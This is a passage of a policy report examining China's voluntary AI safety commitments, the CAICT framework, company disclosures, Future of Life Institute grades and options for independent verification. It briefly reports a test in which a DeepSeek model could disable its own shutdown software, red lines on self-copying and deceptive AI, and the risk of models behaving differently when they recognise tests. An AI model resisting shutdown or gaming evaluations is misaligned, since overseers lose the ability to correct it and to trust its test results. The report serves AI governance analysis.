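Under the Seoul Commitments, the company should already have a threshold for severe risks of this kind. It would judge whether the model had reached the threshold, then add safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse such requests, and assess the remaining risk. If no safeguard could bring that risk below the threshold, the company would have promised not to deploy the model. It could keep dangerous details from the public, but it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate.

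This promise has a large gap because the company sets the threshold, with some outside input, and then judges its own model against it. It could set the threshold too high or convince itself that weak safeguards were enough. If it never set a threshold, the promise to stop would never apply.

Under the AI Safety Commitments, the company would have to follow its own process for managing risks, which should include some response to a finding this serious. If it planned an open-source release, it would also need "appropriate" safety measures. Commitment V would require it to inform the public of potential risks. That commitment has no exception for information that could itself be dangerous, though a general warning would probably satisfy it.

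None of this requires the company to withhold the model. A responsible company might well do so, and could cite its baseline as the reason. But a company with a weak baseline could add a filter, put a warning in the documentation and release the model without clearly breaking any of the six commitments. When the AI Safety Commitments came out, Zhipu was the only one of the 17 companies that had also promised to withhold such a model under the Seoul Commitments. By February 2025 there were three, not including DeepSeek or Alibaba.

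Chinese regulation might still stop the release. According to Concordia AI's review, developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the government. Registration includes a safety assessment, access for regulators before deployment, and approval by provincial and national authorities. However, the tests focus on political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so they could miss the danger. Registration is also less certain to cover a model that a company only offered for download.

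### Does the Chinese text show convergence?

Singer argues that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, citing the similar and sometimes identical language. Singer also thinks the text fits a familiar pattern, in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, before it joins the international effort. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from the first AI summit. Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some of those companies probably knew about the plan early.

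The claim about inspiration is convincing, because CAICT drafted its text seven months after Seoul and the shared list of practices is too long to be a coincidence. The English wording is also a small sign that the drafters had foreign readers in mind. In the English version, self-discipline is the key to earning the trust of "the global community". The 2025 Framework likewise refers to "the international community" in English, but its Chinese text has only 社会信任, "the trust of society".

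AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* goes further than Singer and describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those made in Seoul. That is too strong, because the Chinese drafters had the Seoul text and left out its most demanding part. Singer acknowledges the omission and suggests an economic explanation: after cracking down on technology companies during the COVID years, the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and red lines might have looked like overregulation. This is plausible, but Singer offers no direct evidence of the drafters' reasons.

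Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days after the article appeared, which offers some support for the idea that the domestic commitments could be a step towards the international ones. The other 14 companies had not signed by the time of the summit.

### How much are the promises worth?

Singer also argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. CAICT belongs to the ministry, so a company that wants to stay on good terms with the ministry has a reason to take CAICT's text seriously. But Singer describes the backing as implicit, and the cyberspace regulators, who run the registration process, are the main gatekeepers for public chatbots. A company could therefore neglect its commitments without risking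 its registration, unless those regulators decided to take the commitments into account.

Like the Seoul Commitments, the promises are voluntary and carry no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the Seoul Commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, which quotes Bengio, also cites a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their models had not yet done so. Western companies' voluntary promises are therefore not a very high standard of comparison.

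A more distinctive weakness is that the Chinese commitments set no deadline. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, so anyone could check on its opening day whether they had. The Chinese signatories never had to publish their baselines, so it is hard to show that a company failed to set a "realistic" one.

Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, which seems fair. But CAICT set the deadline after the companies had signed, and none of the six commitments obliged them to meet it.

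## What signatories have disclosed and what has been checked

A company that signs the AI Safety Commitments promises, among other things, to red-team each model before release. It discloses how it keeps that promise by publishing an account of its red team and methods. Verification requires someone outside the company to inspect the team's records or repeat its tests. The public record of who has signed is fairly good, but much less is known about what the companies do, and there is no sign that anyone has systematically verified their accounts.

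### Who has signed

CAICT's January 2026 report lists 22 signatories, five more than in December 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, identifies the new signatories as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of language models. Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest were still not among the signatories.

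The list does not seem to have grown since the July 2025 conference. All five newcomers were already on it by then, and CAICT gave the same total six months later. In February 2026 China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report referred to commitments by 17 Chinese companies, which is the original number. The headlines of Concordia AI's briefings from May to October 2026 mention no new round of signing, though this is weak evidence.

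The alliance has also led a separate set of commitments on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to AI Safety in China. A company can sign both sets, so adding these 13 to the 22 could count some companies twice.

### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance launched a website for the practices CAICT had begun collecting in March. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 items about their practices. The subjects include safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

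CAICT's counts of signatories and disclosing companies are from different dates, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a disclosure rate. Concordia AI's list suggests that there were already 22 signatories in July 2025. If so, and if all 18 disclosing companies were signatories, about four in five signatories had disclosed something.

Each of the 18 companies may have disclosed very little. Together they account for 43 items, an average of 2.4 each, for six commitments. If each item describes one practice at one company, the average company covered fewer than half of its commitments. But Concordia AI calls the items brief summaries of "common practices", so several companies may share an item, in which case we can't tell from the total how much any one company disclosed.

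Concordia AI found the disclosures relatively generic, with no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. CAICT's report describes practices at some named signatories but doesn't link them to the website. China Mobile, for example, has issued internal guidelines that set out the AI safety risks in infrastructure and in providing and using AI services, and give guidance on system architecture and security strategy.

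That is relevant to Commitment I, and it is useful to know that China Mobile has written rules. But CAICT's description doesn't include what level of risk the company accepts, who can stop a release, or whether anyone has ever done so.

The entry on iFlytek is more concrete. The company audits code and runs penetration tests on its model-training platform, interfaces and web administration tools, looking for flaws such as unauthorised access. But CAICT doesn't say when or how often the company does this, or how many flaws it has found and fixed. An outsider could not use either description to check whether the company was keeping its promises.

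### The 2025 Framework

CAICT led the release of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. CAICT's announcement lists Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development among its partners. CAICT and its partners released the framework as members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

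CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions with Tsinghua as its hub. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest reported in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that it had no staff or budget of its own. An official from a centre under the NDRC, the state planning commission, had confirmed in July that its founders had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this support mainly to China's wish to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA therefore gave the Framework an international platform but could not police compliance. Members such as CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory would have to do any testing.

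The first five promises are the same as in 2024. The changes come after that:

- **Commitment VI** now includes assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing misuse in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions AI agents, embodied AI or their "uncontrollable elements".
- **Commitment VII** is new. It covers taking part in international discussions of AI safety and sharing methods for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. It also covers public education and skills training.

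The Framework's wording on misuse improves on the 2024 text. If a company's model gave serious help with making a biological weapon, the company could argue under the 2024 text that it had never promised to look for that danger. That argument would be much weaker under the Framework. However, the Framework doesn't define a high-risk setting or require a company to withhold a dangerous model. It also doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT and is the alliance's secretary general, warned about the misuse of AI in such weapons at the same session.

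The Framework is weaker on loss of control than the text it revises because it drops the only phrase that touched on the subject. Neither CAICT nor CnAISDA has publicly explained the change, though the drafters may have wanted broader language that would not become outdated.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest also wrote in AI Frontiers that some key stakeholders, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader replied under the article that this was highly misleading, because the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first commitments.

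Companies probably did not sign the Framework, since CAICT's announcement names only institutions that launched it. The announcement says CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice, but this most likely means the companies that signed the 2024 text. "Work plan" is a poor description of a document made up of seven promises, but DeepSeek's absence means little if no company was asked to sign.

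There is no sign that DeepSeek withdrew from the original commitments. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the first 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek.

The claim that DeepSeek disclosed its practices is harder to verify. The reader cites the disclosure website, but neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's account names the 18 companies that made disclosures. If there were 22 signatories at the time, four disclosed nothing, and DeepSeek could be one of them. An entry under DeepSeek's name on the website would confirm the claim, which otherwise rests on the reader's word.

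### Have the Seoul signatories published frameworks?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments, which are much easier to check because signatories were due to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, but they had not signed the Seoul text. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence on those two is older.

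The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published such a framework in July 2025, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. They then tested 18 leading models against it. A company could adopt or adapt the framework.

Chinese companies have had little domestic pressure to do so. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This may be starting to change. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

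A company without a published framework may still take precautions. Concordia AI's briefings that autumn also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what would make a company stop, or whether it has weakened its commitments. Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published their earlier pledges to pause, the Future of Life Institute could report that the companies had weakened them.

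### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For its index, staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas that match their expertise. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, and the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, counting an F as 0 and an A+ as 4.3, and then averages the areas.

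| Area | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| **Overall, July 2026** | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| **Overall, December 2025** | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) |

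These are poor grades, though the best company, Anthropic, got only a C+ (2.66), and xAI and the French company Mistral also failed. All three Chinese companies scored lower than in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The 2026 edition added two indicators and a reviewer, so Alibaba's small drop may not reflect a change in its conduct. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half, which is harder to attribute to those additions.

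The index does not test compliance with the Chinese commitments, and several of its indicators, such as whistleblower protection and military use of AI, cover things the signatories never promised. The F grades for risk assessment are the most relevant, because Commitment II requires testing before release. But the reviewers gave these grades largely because they had little or nothing to assess. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it can't independently verify what companies report. Zhipu answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

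The institute briefed the reviewers on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge the companies only by Western disclosure habits. It also reports that companies without a framework received some credit for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Developers disclose just as little about individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. Seven of the nine developers are signatories, if ByteDance counts through its cloud business.

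On these figures, outsiders usually have no test results to examine, but 96 percent is not the rate of broken promises. Many of the models came out before December 2024, companies may have tested them privately, and the commitments do not require anyone to publish test results.

They can still test the models themselves. For example, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safeguards than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. Such a test can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the developer red-teamed it before release or what the developer did about the results.

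### What a systematic check would involve

Researchers have checked American promises more directly. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

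Nobody appears to have published a similar study of the Chinese commitments, though parts of one would be easy to do. For Commitment V, a researcher could score each signatory on whether the documentation for its recent models covers capabilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks. This would not require the companies' cooperation.

Commitment II would be harder to check. A researcher could count the releases that included an account of red-teaming, but a missing account would not prove that the company had skipped the tests. The researcher would need internal records to check whether a company encrypts business data or runs regular penetration tests. The "realistic" risk baselines are too vague to score.

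A study that used only public evidence would therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. The White House study has the same limitation, since a careful company that publishes little will get a low score. Even so, a public scorecard would give signatories a reason to publish more. The 43 items on CAICT's website don't give them that reason if readers can't compare companies.

### What CAICT proposes

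When CAICT announced the Framework in July 2025, it named disclosure and "test verification" as ways to put the promises into practice. In its 2026 report, it went a little further and suggested that the industry could use its commitments, trials in controlled test environments ("sandboxes") and cooperation with third parties to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. It described this as something for the future and gave no timetable.

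The report gives the example of a pilot in Singapore, where companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework. The organisers published a report on shared problems and good practice. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control. An auditor could use such a standard to judge whether a company's safety team and procedures under Commitment I were adequate.

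CAICT has the technical skill to do much of this testing itself, but it would not be fully independent. It drafted the commitments, recruits companies to the programme, and belongs to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Its AI Safety Benchmark would also have to change, because entry is voluntary and most results are anonymous. A verifier would have to name the companies and report failures as well as passes.

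Independent verification is rare in other countries too. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company in its index had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. In September 2026 the leaders of companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed a White House accord that calls for independent outside evaluators and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, according to China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). Unlike the accord, the two Chinese texts include no promise of outside evaluation.

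In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, calls for a higher standard, with third parties running tests that others can repeat and tamper-evident records of what AI systems do after release. Cryptography could let a company prove that something happened without revealing its model or data. Dong also warns that a one-off certificate is not enough, because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
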